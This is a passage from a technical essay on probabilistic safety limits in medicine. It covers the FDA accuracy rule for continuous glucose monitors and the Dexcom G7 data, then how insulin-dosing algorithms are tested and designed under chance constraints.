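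Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, constrain a learned decision rule in a similar way, but apply their method to a military scoring system that American commanders used in the Vietnam War. The method maximises the expected outcome while limiting the posterior probability that the new rule makes things worse than the old one. It calculates this probability for groups of similar cases and then averages it over the population. Because the limit applies only to the average, a small group can still be at high risk.

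Other designs penalize toxicity instead of limiting the probability of overdose. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) makes a dose less likely to be chosen as its estimated toxicity rises, and the designers must calibrate the strength of this penalty before the trial. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a neural network on simulated trials to raise, keep or lower the dose. The network received 1 point for a correct final recommendation and lost 1 point for a wrong one and 0.05 points for each toxicity. In 5,000 test scenarios, it gave 18% of patients an unsafe dose, compared with 27% to 29% for four conventional designs, but it found the right dose 56% of the time, compared with about 59% for the conventional designs. Without the toxicity penalty, the network's accuracy rose to about 60%, and the share of patients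 on unsafe doses rose to between 32% and 36%.

A penalty does not cap the probability of an overdose, so the 18% resulted from training and nobody had specified it in advance. Setting the points still involves a value judgement. At 0.05 points per toxicity, making a right recommendation instead of a wrong one offsets the penalty for 40 toxicities, in trials of 24 to 60 patients.

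## The United States accuracy rule for continuous glucose monitors

United States regulations set the same tolerances for every manufacturer of one class of diabetes sensor, whereas the designers of each cancer trial chose their own. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied these tolerances since March 2018, and *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added them to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355.

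A continuous glucose monitor uses a small probe under the skin to measure glucose in the surrounding fluid, typically every five minutes. It sends the readings to a phone or to software that controls an insulin pump. A reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is low, and one above 180 is high. Insulin lowers glucose, and too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death.

When software doses insulin from the readings, a sensor error can cause a dosing error before anyone notices. Suppose the software aims for 120 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL (the figures are invented). If the patient is already at 120, the right dose is zero. A reading that is 15% too high leads to a dose of about a third of a unit, which lowers the patient's glucose to about 102. A reading that is 40% too high leads to almost one unit, which lowers it to about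 72, close to a low. Real dosing software also uses trends and earlier doses, but it still depends on the sensor.

### The clauses as chance constraints

To test a sensor, investigators compare its readings with laboratory measurements of blood drawn at about the same time. Under the rule, R is the difference between the two, expressed in mg/dL for readings below 70 and as a percentage of the laboratory value for higher readings.

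For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of readings within 15 mg/dL of the reference value must exceed 85%. This is the same as requiring the upper 95% bound on P(R > 15) to be below 15%, so τ is 15 mg/dL, ε is 15% and δ is 5%. The table translates all eleven clauses for adults.

| Clause | Sensor reading | What counts as a breach | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 70 | Off by more than 15 mg/dL | 15% | 5% |
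| D | Below 70 | Off by more than 40 mg/dL | 2% | 5% |
| B | 70 to 180 | Off by more than 15% | 30% | 5% |
| E | 70 to 180 | Off by more than 40% | 1% | 5% |
| C | Above 180 | Off by more than 15% | 20% | 5% |
| F | Above 180 | Off by more than 40% | 1% | 5% |
| G | Any | Off by more than 20% | 13% | 5% |
| H | Below 70 | Blood glucose is above 180 | None in the study | Not stated |
| I | Above 180 | Blood glucose is below 70 | None in the study | Not stated |
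| J | Rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute | Blood glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute | 1% in the study | Not stated |
| K | Falling by more than 1 mg/dL per minute | Blood glucose is rising by more than 2 mg/dL per minute | 1% in the study | Not stated |

A sensor has to pass every clause. If its true error rate breaks one of the first seven limits, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that clause, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing the whole rule. However, having many clauses also gives an adequate sensor more ways to fail by chance.

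A manufacturer could also make a sensor look more accurate by having it display no reading when the signal is doubtful. The rule therefore prohibits clinically significant gaps in the data, but it sets no numerical limit.

### Stacked limits and the size of an error

Clause A allows at most 15% of readings below 70 mg/dL to be off by more than 15 mg/dL. On its own, it would not limit how far those errors exceed 15 mg/dL, which is the usual objection to a chance constraint. FDA therefore set two more limits on readings below 70 mg/dL. At most 2% may be off by more than 40 mg/dL, and none in the study may occur when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL.

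Together, these clauses limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average size of the worst errors. If the ban in clause H also held outside the study, a low reading could be wrong by at most 140 mg/dL, because the lowest number a Dexcom sensor displays is 40 and the true level could be no higher than 180. With only clause A and the ban, the worst 15% of errors could all be that large. Clause D allows only 2% of errors to be above 40 mg/dL, so the other 13% could be at most 40. The average of the worst 15% would then be at most (2 × 140 + 13 × 40)/15, or about 53 mg/dL.

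So stacking answers much of the objection, but errors that fall between two thresholds still count equally. The percentage limits also treat readings that are too high and too low alike, although it is the too-high readings that lead to insulin overdoses. For example, a patient at 54 mg/dL urgently needs sugar, but a sensor reading of 75 is off by 39%, which is within the 40% limit.

*Continuous glucose control in the ICU* repeats a 2013 recommendation for glucose meters in intensive care that combines limits in a similar way: 98% of readings should fall within 12.5% of the reference value, and the remaining 2% within 20%. An error grid instead sorts each pair of device and reference readings into zones by the likely effect of the error on treatment. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* describes a criterion that 99% of values fall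 in the two mildest zones, A and B.

The two approaches can make the same sensor look very different. *Measurement Performance of Two Continuous Tissue Glucose Monitoring Systems* tested the older Dexcom G5 and FreeStyle Libre on 20 people. About 25% of readings at the time of a treatment decision were off by more than 15 mg/dL or 15%, yet more than 99.5% of results were in zones A and B of the grid. A grid accounts directly for clinical consequences, but somebody has to decide where the zones begin and end.

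### Results for one sensor

In April 2025, FDA cleared the Dexcom G7 15 Day, a sensor for adults that lasts up to 15 days. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (2025) reports 20,255 pairs of sensor and laboratory values from 130 people. The table compares these results with those from adults who wore the Dexcom G6, the first sensor in the class. The G6 results come from the copy of FDA's review in Innolitics' *Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*. Lower 95% bounds are in brackets.

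| Readings and error limit | Bound must exceed | Dexcom G6 (2018) | Dexcom G7 15 Day (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70, within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 88.5% (85.4%) | 93.2% (89.3%) |
| Below 70, within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.3% (98.6%) | 99.5% (98.8%) |
| 70 to 180, within 15% | 70% | 74.1% (71.4%) | 85.4% (83.0%) |
| 70 to 180, within 40% | 99% | 99.3% (99.1%) | 99.7% (99.4%) |
| Above 180, within 15% | 80% | 85.5% (82.8%) | 88.9% (85.4%) |
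| Above 180, within 40% | 99% | 99.9% (99.9%) | 99.9% (99.8%) |

The G7 also had 93.7% of all readings within 20%, with a lower confidence bound of 92.0%, above the required 87%. It therefore passed all seven clauses that use a confidence bound, most of them comfortably.

Clause J is harder to judge because its wording makes the denominator ambiguous. Blood glucose was falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute in 218 of the pairs, and in two of those the sensor showed a rise of more than 1 mg/dL per minute. That is 0.9% of the rapid falls but only 0.01% of all rate measurements. The sensor passes either way, but if the rapid falls are the right denominator, it passes only because the clause requires no confidence bound. The 95% upper bound would be about 2.9%, even treating the pairs as independent.

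The rule groups readings by the value the sensor displayed, which makes sense because the software can act only on that value. But this counts a missed low among the normal readings, where many accurate readings dilute it. In the G7 study, blood glucose was below 40 mg/dL in only two pairs, and in one of them the sensor showed a value between 81 and 120. Neither ban covers this dangerous error, and in clause E it is one breach among 10,488 readings. An alert set at 55 mg/dL missed 17.4% of 298 low events. Manufacturers have to publish their missed-alert rates, but the rule doesn't limit those rates.

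### What a ban can establish

None of the G7's readings broke clause H or clause I. Both clauses require zero reversals in the study data, but meeting them does not show that the probability of a reversal is zero. With no reversals among 7,575 readings above 180, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.04%, or one in 2,500, if the readings are independent. At that upper bound, someone who spends six hours a day above 180, and so receives 72 readings in that time, would have a reversal about every five weeks.

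Readings from the same person aren't independent, so the real bound is weaker. If we count people instead of readings, finding no reversals among 130 people is compatible with up to 2.3% of people having at least one reversal over a similar set of measurements.

A ban also becomes harder to satisfy as the study grows. Suppose a sensor's true reversal rate is one in 10,000 and the readings are independent. The sensor has an 82% chance of passing with 2,000 readings, 47% with 7,575 and 14% with 20,000. A larger study helps a good sensor pass the clauses with confidence bounds, because the bound moves closer to the true rate. The ban instead gives manufacturers an incentive to collect less data, and the regulation sets no minimum number of readings.

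FDA could avoid this by setting a small tolerance with a confidence bound. With a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, for example, a large enough study could pass with one or two reversals. FDA would have to state openly how many dangerous errors it accepts, and a ban may appeal partly because it avoids that.

### Repeated readings from the same people

The confidence bound in the other clauses depends on how much information the readings contain. For a share p̂ among n independent readings, the usual approximation to the lower bound is

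p̂ − 1.645 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

With 300 readings, the lower bound exceeds 85% when about 88% of them, or 265, are within range. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* omits the bound and restates the clause as requiring at least 85% of values within range. A sensor with 258 of 300 readings within range, or 86%, would satisfy that version but fail the actual rule, because its lower bound is about 82.7%.

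The 300 readings do not come from 300 people, however. A sensor that sits badly in one person's arm may read high all day, so ten readings from that person tell us much less than one reading from each of ten people. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If each person contributes m readings, and ρ is the correlation between two readings from the same person in whether they are within range, then

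design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the effective sample is the number of readings divided by the design effect.

Suppose 30 people contribute ten readings each and ρ is one third. The design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 300 readings are equivalent to 75 independent ones. With n = 75, the required share rises to about 91%, so the sensor may have at most 28 bad readings out of 300 instead of 35.

Taking more readings from the same people barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 readings from each of the 30 people, the total rises to 3,000, but the design effect rises to 34, so the effective sample is only 88. Taking ten readings from each of 300 people would also give 3,000 readings, but with an effective sample of 750.

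The G7 sensor's result for low readings was 93.2%, with a lower bound of 89.3%. If its 2,192 low readings had been independent, the bound would have been about 92.3%. The wider gap between the result and its bound corresponds to a design effect of roughly 19 and an effective sample of about 110, fewer than the 130 people in the study. That can happen when a minority of participants supply most of the low readings.

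The 93.2% also can't be a simple share of the readings. In FDA's finer breakdown, 79.0% of the 286 readings below 54 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL, as were 91.5% of the 1,906 readings from 54 to 69 mg/dL. Pooling them gives 89.9%. The summary does not explain the difference, but a calculation that gives less weight to people with many low readings could produce it. A result of 89.9% would still pass clause A if the readings carried as much information as just over 100 independent ones.

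FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Eversense 365, a sensor that a clinician implants for up to a year, appears to use another method. In it, 87.2% of 3,040 low readings were within 15 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 86.3%. That bound and those for the higher ranges almost exactly match the formula's results if every reading is independent, although the readings came from 110 people. A design effect of about 5 would lower the low-range bound to 85%. By the same calculation, the design effect was about 7 for the G6 and 19 for the G7.

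The 85% figure is only a point of comparison here, because FDA regulates steroid-coated sensors under a separate section, 862.1357. But the comparison shows that a 95% confidence level does not mean much until the regulator also specifies how to handle repeated readings. Section 862.1355 requires a one-sided 95% bound but does not specify how to calculate it. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* describes wide differences between studies in reference measurements, pairing of readings and statistical methods.

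Even a correct bound on the pooled share would not protect each individual. As with the two antibiotic dosing systems, a 15% error rate could mean occasional errors for every user or constant errors for 15% of them. *The Clinical Benefits and Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* notes that pooled averages can hide patients with much larger errors, and recommends a further requirement on how much accuracy varies between patients. This would be useful for insulin dosing, because a run of wrong readings in one person can cause several wrong doses in a row.

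The probability also depends on the conditions of the study. In the main G6 study, investigators raised and lowered the glucose of participants aged 13 and over to test the sensor across its range. This produces low readings that would otherwise be scarce, but daily life has a different mix of stable and changing levels. In the study of the G5 and the FreeStyle Libre, accuracy differed between clinic visits, home use and periods of rapid change.

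### Who chose the limits

FDA explains in its order that the limits, together with the other requirements, provide "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", but it does not derive 85% or 70% from a calculation of harm. Dexcom applied for the new classification in December 2017, and FDA granted it less than four months later, based on the G6 data. In all six rows of the results table, the limit is 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points below the G6's lower bound. The simplest explanation is that FDA rounded down from the performance of a sensor it had already judged acceptable, but the regulator and the company could instead have agreed on the limits before the study.

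Basing the limit on the first product has a practical justification. AJMC's *FDA Approves Dexcom G6, Streamlines Review for Similar Interoperable CGMs* reported that FDA saw the G6 as an opportunity to reduce regulatory burdens. Later sensors that meet the same criteria can use a shorter review. But the limit reflects what was achievable in 2018, and a limit derived from the number of insulin overdoses patients should accept might have been different.

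The international standard for home blood glucose meters is much stricter. It requires 95% of values to be within 15 mg/dL or 15% of the reference, according to *Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring During Three Closed-Loop Home Studies*. The G7 would not meet this standard. But a monitor offers features that a meter cannot, such as alarms during sleep and a reading every five minutes. In its summary, FDA tells users to base decisions on trends and several readings in a row.

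The rule sets no numerical limits for children. A manufacturer has to show accuracy "similar" to that in adults, or justify having no data from children, and FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough. In the G6 studies, 76.1% of children's low readings were within 15 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 67.5%, and 93.8% were within 40 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 88.8%. Both results would have failed the adult limits. The small sample of 352 low readings does not explain why the percentages themselves were lower. In the two higher ranges, the children's results met the adult limits. FDA authorised the G6 from the age of two. A numerical constraint for this subgroup would have required FDA to decide differently or make an explicit exception.

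The usual approach for medical devices leaves even more to judgement. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow it and choose different values of τ and ε. This flexibility is necessary for a standard that covers everything from thermometers to heart valves, but it lets the company that profits from a device decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the regulator's review.

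FDA's summaries for the G7 and the Eversense 365 both list ISO 14971 among their references, so the accuracy rule and that standard apply together. The rule limits measurement error, and the manufacturer still has to judge the harm that the remaining errors might cause. One risk FDA lists is connecting a sensor to an insulin-dosing system that needs better accuracy than the sensor provides. FDA addresses this risk through secure data transmission, usability testing and labelling, rather than through the accuracy limits. This suggests that FDA expects the maker of the dosing system to read the sensor's published results and decide whether the sensor is accurate enough.

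Because the limit is public, outsiders can check a product against it. Doctors outside the United States can use it too, and *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America* advises them to prefer sensors that meet the American requirements.

The accuracy limits do not appear to have changed since 2018. A 2026 record in Innolitics' *Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* still contains the 85% clause, and in September 2026 Innolitics' *Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System, Factory Calibrated* still listed the device type under the same regulation. FDA widened access in 2026 by clearing the first monitor that families can buy without a prescription for children aged two and over, but only for children who do not use insulin. Sensors have also improved. In the normal range, about 15% of the G7's readings are off by more than 15%, but a new sensor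 with nearly twice that error rate could still pass clause B.

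## Insulin-dosing algorithms and the probability of low blood sugar

In automated insulin delivery, software uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor to control an insulin pump. The system is meant for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Engineers call it a closed loop or an artificial pancreas.

If the algorithm gives too little insulin, it can give more later. The pump can't remove insulin, so after too large a dose the algorithm can only stop the pump and wait for the insulin to wear off. Food would raise the patient's glucose, but a sleeping patient can't eat. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, note that designers make these algorithms cautious for this reason. But giving less insulin leaves glucose higher, and high glucose causes permanent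 organ damage.

Low glucose is the natural event to constrain. Let R be how far a patient's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL at its lowest point in a night, and set the threshold τ to 0. The constraint P(R > 0) ≤ ε limits the share of nights with low glucose. The algorithm also needs the objective of keeping glucose out of the high range, because otherwise a pump could satisfy the constraint by never delivering insulin, which would kill the patient.

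Testing a small ε on a real person is slow and dangerous. It takes 2,995 nights without a low to test a tolerance of 0.1%, which is more than eight years for one patient, and every low could injure them. Researchers have mostly used simulated patients instead.

### Making simulated lows more frequent

O'Kelly and colleagues used a 2008 version of a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, which the FDA accepts for preclinical trials. Its equations describe how a person digests carbohydrates and how glucose and insulin change in the body. It runs about 72,000 times faster than real time, so simulating an eight-hour night takes less than half a second.

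The simplest way to estimate a probability with a simulator is to draw many random nights and find the fraction with low blood sugar. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, is inefficient for rare events. If one night in 1,000 has a low, 100,000 simulated nights produce about 100 lows, and the standard error is still about 10% of the estimate.

Importance sampling draws dangerous nights more often than they would really occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Let x describe a night, p₀(x) be how likely that night is in the model of normal life, and q(x) be how likely it is in the altered sample. With n simulated nights, the estimate is

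P(R > 0) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [ p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) ] × 1{R(xᵢ) > 0}.

The last factor is 1 for a night with a low and 0 for any other night.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient eats a very large evening meal on 1% of nights, has low blood sugar (a "low") on 20% of those nights, and never has a low on other nights. The true probability of a low on any given night is 0.2%. In 1,000 ordinary simulated nights, we would expect two lows, and the standard error would be about 0.14 percentage points, or 70% of the probability itself. If half of the simulated nights instead had a very large meal, we would expect 100 lows, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate would still be 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%, but the standard error would fall to about 0.02 percentage points.

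The ideal sample would contain only nights with lows, but constructing it requires knowing the probability we are trying to estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to approach it in steps. They simulated 1,000 nights, found the 1% with the lowest glucose, and shifted the sampling distribution towards nights like those. They repeated this with the new distribution, moving the cut-off towards 70 mg/dL. They also limited how far the distribution could move, because otherwise the weights can become numerically unstable.

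The tests covered one virtual child, one adolescent and one adult, with 100,000 simulated nights for each. Over the same number of nights, the method found 2 to 10 times as many episodes of low blood sugar as ordinary sampling, and the variance of its estimates was 2 to 4 times lower. The improvement was largest for the child, whose episodes were rarest. The number of simulations needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so this reduction saves half to three quarters of the simulations. The abstract gives a saving of about ten times, which would fit better if the reduction were in the standard deviation, the quantity plotted in the paper's chart.

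The sampler concentrated on nights when the patient overate, probably because the software responds to a large meal with a lot of insulin, some of which is still working after the meal is digested. But a sampler that concentrates on one cause can neglect others. In the invented example, if ordinary nights also have a 0.1% chance of a low, the true probability is about 0.3%. Each low on an ordinary night has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or about 2, so it counts roughly 100 times as much as a low after a large meal. In about 61% of runs, no such low appears among the 500 ordinary nights, and the estimate is close to 0.2%, a third too low. Importance sampling is correct on average over many runs, but someone with only one of these runs would see a small standard error that doesn't reveal the mistake.

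The result also depends on p₀, the model of normal life. O'Kelly and colleagues took evening meals and fasting times from a survey of the United States population. Each virtual patient also has 61 physiological values, such as rates of digestion and insulin clearance. The researchers first tried to create new patients by fitting a distribution to the ten existing virtual patients in each age group. About 40% of a million patients drawn from it developed dangerously low blood sugar within a short time without taking any insulin. The distribution was clearly wrong, so they instead made small changes to each existing patient, letting every value vary within a range a tenth as wide as that of the age group. The final probabilities therefore describe close copies of three virtual people, whose meals vary much more than their physiology.

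### Searching for a controller that meets a target

Simulation can also help design the dosing algorithm. Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, looked for the controller with the lowest probability of reaching a bad state. They also posed the reverse problem of finding the largest disturbance, such as a meal, that a given controller can handle without exceeding a permitted probability of failure. Their controllers adjusted insulin continuously. Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, extended the approach to controllers that, like real ones, receive a noisy reading every five minutes.

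Both papers use PID controllers, a common industrial type. A PID controller calculates the insulin rate from the gap between measured and desired glucose, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. The designer must choose a weight for each term. The 2019 method uses a fast, approximate simulation to search for weights, then checks the best candidate with a slower solver that has proven limits on its numerical errors. If the candidate fails, the method tries a controller with more terms.

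A simulated day counts as safe if glucose stays between 4 and 16 mmol/L (72 to 288 mg/dL) and ends the day within 0.25 mmol/L of 6.11 mmol/L (110 mg/dL). The range extends much further above 6.11 mmol/L than below it because the designers wanted to exclude lows strictly but tolerate some high readings after meals. They required at least 95% of days to be safe, so ε is 5%. This is a joint chance constraint because glucose has to stay within the range at every moment of the day.

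| Terms in the controller | 99% interval for the share of safe days |
|---|---|
| Current gap | 0.938 to 0.988 |
| Current and accumulated gap | 0.939 to 0.989 |
| Current gap, accumulated gap and rate of change | 0.942 to 0.992 |

The best controller's interval contains the target of 0.95, so the test doesn't show whether the controller meets it. The true share of safe days could be 0.945, just below the target, or as high as 0.98. The interval corresponds to an exceedance probability between 0.8% and 5.8%, or about 3 to 21 unsafe days a year. Passing the controller because the interval's midpoint, 0.967, is above the target would repeat the mistake of comparing a point estimate with the limit. The three intervals also overlap almost completely, so they don't show that the extra terms help.

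This failure came mostly from the statistical design rather than from insulin dosing. The researchers had fixed the width of the interval at 0.05 in advance, so a controller could pass only if the midpoint was at least 0.975. By the normal approximation, an interval of that width around 0.967 takes about 340 simulated days. Around 690 days would have narrowed the interval enough to keep its lower end above 0.95, if the estimate had stayed the same. Planning for the larger number from the start could have settled the question within the simulation with modest extra computing.

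The search also keeps the best interval among the candidates it verifies, so a 99% confidence level for each interval doesn't guarantee 99% confidence for the one it keeps. With ten verified candidates, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value could be as high as 10%.

Even a clear pass wouldn't have given the probability of low blood sugar, because a day can also fail by going above 16 mmol/L or ending away from the target. Shmarov and colleagues ran 1,000 further simulations of each controller and reported no sustained high or low episodes. The simulated patient's meals were also unusually regular. Lunch averaged 70 grams of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 10 grams, and the gap between meals averaged five hours with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Lunch would be more than half an hour early or late on fewer than 3 days in 1,000, so the 95% target means much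 less for a patient who sometimes skips it.

### Algorithms that may return no solution

A different approach is to let the algorithm refuse to recommend a new treatment when the data don't show that it is safe. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms with this kind of guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Let D be the available data, a(D) the dosing rule that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of harm that is positive when the rule is unacceptable. The requirement is

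Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As before, δ is the permitted failure rate over repeated datasets.

Thomas and colleagues object that ordinary chance constraints require the user to know the distribution behind the probability. A dosing rule either causes low blood sugar on more than 1% of nights or it doesn't, but a doctor can't know which rules do. Thomas and colleagues propose instead to constrain the probability that the algorithm returns a bad rule, which the algorithm can control using data. Their objection holds for the original method of Charnes and Cooper, which assumed known distributions, but is weaker against a constraint that includes a confidence level. If g = P(R > τ) − ε, the Seldonian requirement is the same nested probability as in the complete form of a chance constraint. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge chance constraints that work from samples, but argue that these usually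 depend on restrictive assumptions about the shape of the problem.

Their standard procedure has two stages:

1. **Candidate selection.** The algorithm sets aside part of the data, 20% in their main examples, and uses it to pick the one rule with the best expected performance among those it predicts will pass the safety test.
2. **Safety test.** On the remaining data, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on g for that rule. If the bound is 0 or lower, it returns the rule. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

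Searching for a rule on one set of data and testing it on another reduces the chance of returning an unsafe rule that passed by luck. If 20 unsafe rules each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

The confidence bound determines how much data the test needs. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution within a known range. For a share of bad days observed over m independent days, it adds a margin of

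√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

At 95% confidence, reducing this margin to 1 percentage point takes about 15,000 days (41 years) of data, even if no lows occur. An exact calculation for that case takes 299 days. To reduce the data needed, Thomas and colleagues often use Student's t-test, which is only approximately correct. They call the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian.

For insulin, they worked with injections before meals instead of a pump. A common formula for the dose is

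dose = (current glucose − target glucose)/CF + carbohydrates/CR,

where CF and CR are personal settings. Take a patient at 200 mg/dL with a target of 120 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With a CF of 40 and a CR of 10, the dose is 2 + 6 = 8 units. Lowering CR to 8 raises it to 9.5. Doctors usually adjust the settings every three to six months, and the aim was to automate this for patients who can't see a specialist that often.

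The insulin algorithm tests a short, fixed list of possible changes to the settings, all on the same records rather than on separate splits of the data, and uses a stricter confidence level for each. With four candidates and a δ of 5%, each bound has a 1% failure rate. The algorithm reweights the recorded days to estimate what each candidate would have done, and returns the best performer among those that pass. If none passes, the patient keeps the current settings.

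In 200 simulated trials, this algorithm never returned settings that increased the prevalence of low glucose, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A conventional learning algorithm often returned settings that made low glucose more prevalent, even though its objective penalized it.

With no failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. But the 200 trials include those in which the algorithm kept the old settings and so could not fail. If it had changed the settings in only 50 trials, the bound on the failure rate of its changes would be 5.8%.

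The constraint is also relative to the current settings. R is the increase in the average prevalence of lows over its level under those settings, τ is 0, and δ is the upper limit on P(R > 0) over datasets. A patient who already has frequent lows could therefore keep having them. Thomas and colleagues describe a version with a fixed limit, which would be better for that patient. Returning "No Solution Found" is safe only if the current treatment is safe, and settings that once worked can become dangerous after a patient loses weight or starts exercising.

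The t-test can also fail when the records contain no severe lows, which is when a safety guarantee matters most. Suppose a user counts each day as 1 if it includes a severe low and 0 otherwise. With no severe lows, the average and standard deviation are both zero for the current settings and for every candidate with matching records, so all of these candidates pass, whether the records cover a year or a week. But if the true rate is 5% a day, a week has a 70% chance of containing no severe lows. An exact bound for rare events would avoid this problem, but the algorithm would then return "No Solution Found" more often.

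### Guaranteeing safety for every patient within stated bounds

Instead of estimating a probability, designers can list everything that might vary, set limits on it, and prove that the controller is safe for every combination within those limits, so the guarantee needs no ε. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller of this kind, designed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

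The proof uses a model with three changing quantities: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin on glucose. It assumes that each of the patient's four physiological rates lies within a known range, and that food adds glucose no faster than a known maximum. The controller doesn't need advance information about meals or exact values for the patient's rates, but it does need the patient's resting glucose.

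Glucose can't leave the range if it always turns back at the edge. At 180 mg/dL, the insulin at work has to lower glucose faster than the largest permitted meal can raise it. At 70 mg/dL, the controller has cut its demand for insulin to zero, so the body has to recover unaided. In the model, an average patient's glucose closes 2.8% of the gap to its resting level each minute. With a resting level of 80 mg/dL, that is 0.28 mg/dL per minute at the lower edge, and any insulin still working has to lower glucose more slowly than this. The pump also has to be strong enough, and the body has to clear insulin fast enough. The theorem applies only when all of these conditions hold, so a designer has to check them for the chosen ranges.

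Singh and colleagues tested the controller on the three-state model and then on a more detailed 13-state simulator, which is related to the earlier one that O'Kelly and colleagues used.

| Simulated test | Patients | Time in range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, average patient | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three states, insulin three times as potent | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
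| Three states, random patients and meals | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Thirteen states, fasting | 6 | 99.65% | 0% | 0.35% |
| Thirteen states, three meals a day | 6 | 93.40% | 0% | 6.60% |

The results on the detailed simulator are good by clinical standards, since the international consensus target is at least 70% of readings in this range. But the guarantee depends on the model. The theorem rules out any reading above 180, but with three meals a day all six simulated patients exceeded that level, for between 1.25% and 10.42% of the time. Singh and colleagues say that extending the proof to the detailed model is an open problem.

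The absence of lows is limited evidence that the controller prevents them. In the two single-patient tests, glucose never fell below 80, the resting level at which the patients started. Three of the four rival controllers also kept glucose at or above 80, so these simulations barely tested the lower limit. None of the six patients on the detailed simulator had a low, but that result is statistically compatible with up to 39% of similar patients having one.

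The model assumes that outside events can raise glucose but never lower it, so the insulin pump is the only outside influence that can cause a low. Exercise doesn't fit easily with this assumption. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of a patient who ran a marathon the day before and has become far more sensitive to insulin. The proof covers that patient only if the new sensitivity is within the assumed range. The three-state model also leaves out the time insulin takes to reach the blood from under the skin and the delay in sensor readings. Both delays make overdosing easier, because the algorithm can add insulin before the effect of the last dose appears in the readings.

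The guarantee also assumes that the controller's estimates of insulin in the blood are never off by more than a fixed amount. The controller makes these estimates from glucose readings because it can't measure the insulin directly. Singh and colleagues set the limit on the error at three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, 0.27% of them exceed that limit. With an estimate every five minutes, that is about 0.8 a day for each estimated quantity. A brief excess may do no harm, but the theorem no longer applies when it happens.

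Choosing the range of patients also sets a tolerance. Suppose a designer sets the range for each of the four physiological rates to cover 95% of patients. If the rates vary independently, only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of patients are within all four ranges. The worst-case guarantee is then a chance constraint over patients with ε = 19%. To cover 99% of patients, each range has to cover about 99.75%. Wider ranges make the conditions harder to satisfy, and if the ranges are wide enough, no controller can satisfy them.

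Worst-case proofs still have an advantage over random testing, because a correct proof covers rare combinations of patient values that random tests can miss. Suppose three of a simulated patient's values vary independently and a controller fails only when all three are in the most dangerous tenth of their ranges. One random patient in 1,000 would have that combination, so a test on 100 patients would miss it about 90% of the time.

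### When the simulator or the bounds are wrong

More simulation reduces the random error in an estimate but does not correct errors in the simulator. If a simulator gives a 0.1% chance of low blood sugar per night and a patient's true chance is 1%, a million simulated nights would produce a very precise estimate of 0.1%. The 99% interval of Shmarov and colleagues has the same limitation. Their solver guarantees an accurate solution to the equations, but the procedure does not check whether the equations describe the patient.

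Importance sampling makes it easy to test how some errors affect the estimate. If the simulator's equations are right but its assumptions about meals are wrong, we can recalculate the weights without running new simulations. In the invented example, suppose the patient eats a very large meal on 3% of nights instead of 1%. The weight of each low rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and the same 100 simulated lows give a probability of 0.6% instead of 0.2%. A safety report could show how much the estimate changes under several plausible patterns of eating. Reweighting can't show the effect of something the simulator leaves out, such as a blocked pump or an illness.

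Of these methods, the Seldonian one depends least on a simulator, because it can learn from a patient's own records. In the insulin experiment, a simulator supplied those records, so the results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions about the data are met. With a real patient, the test would still depend on future months resembling the recorded ones. That is a weaker assumption than that the equations for the patient's metabolism are right, but the method needs three to six months of data before it can improve dosing, and much longer if the constraint concerns a severe event.

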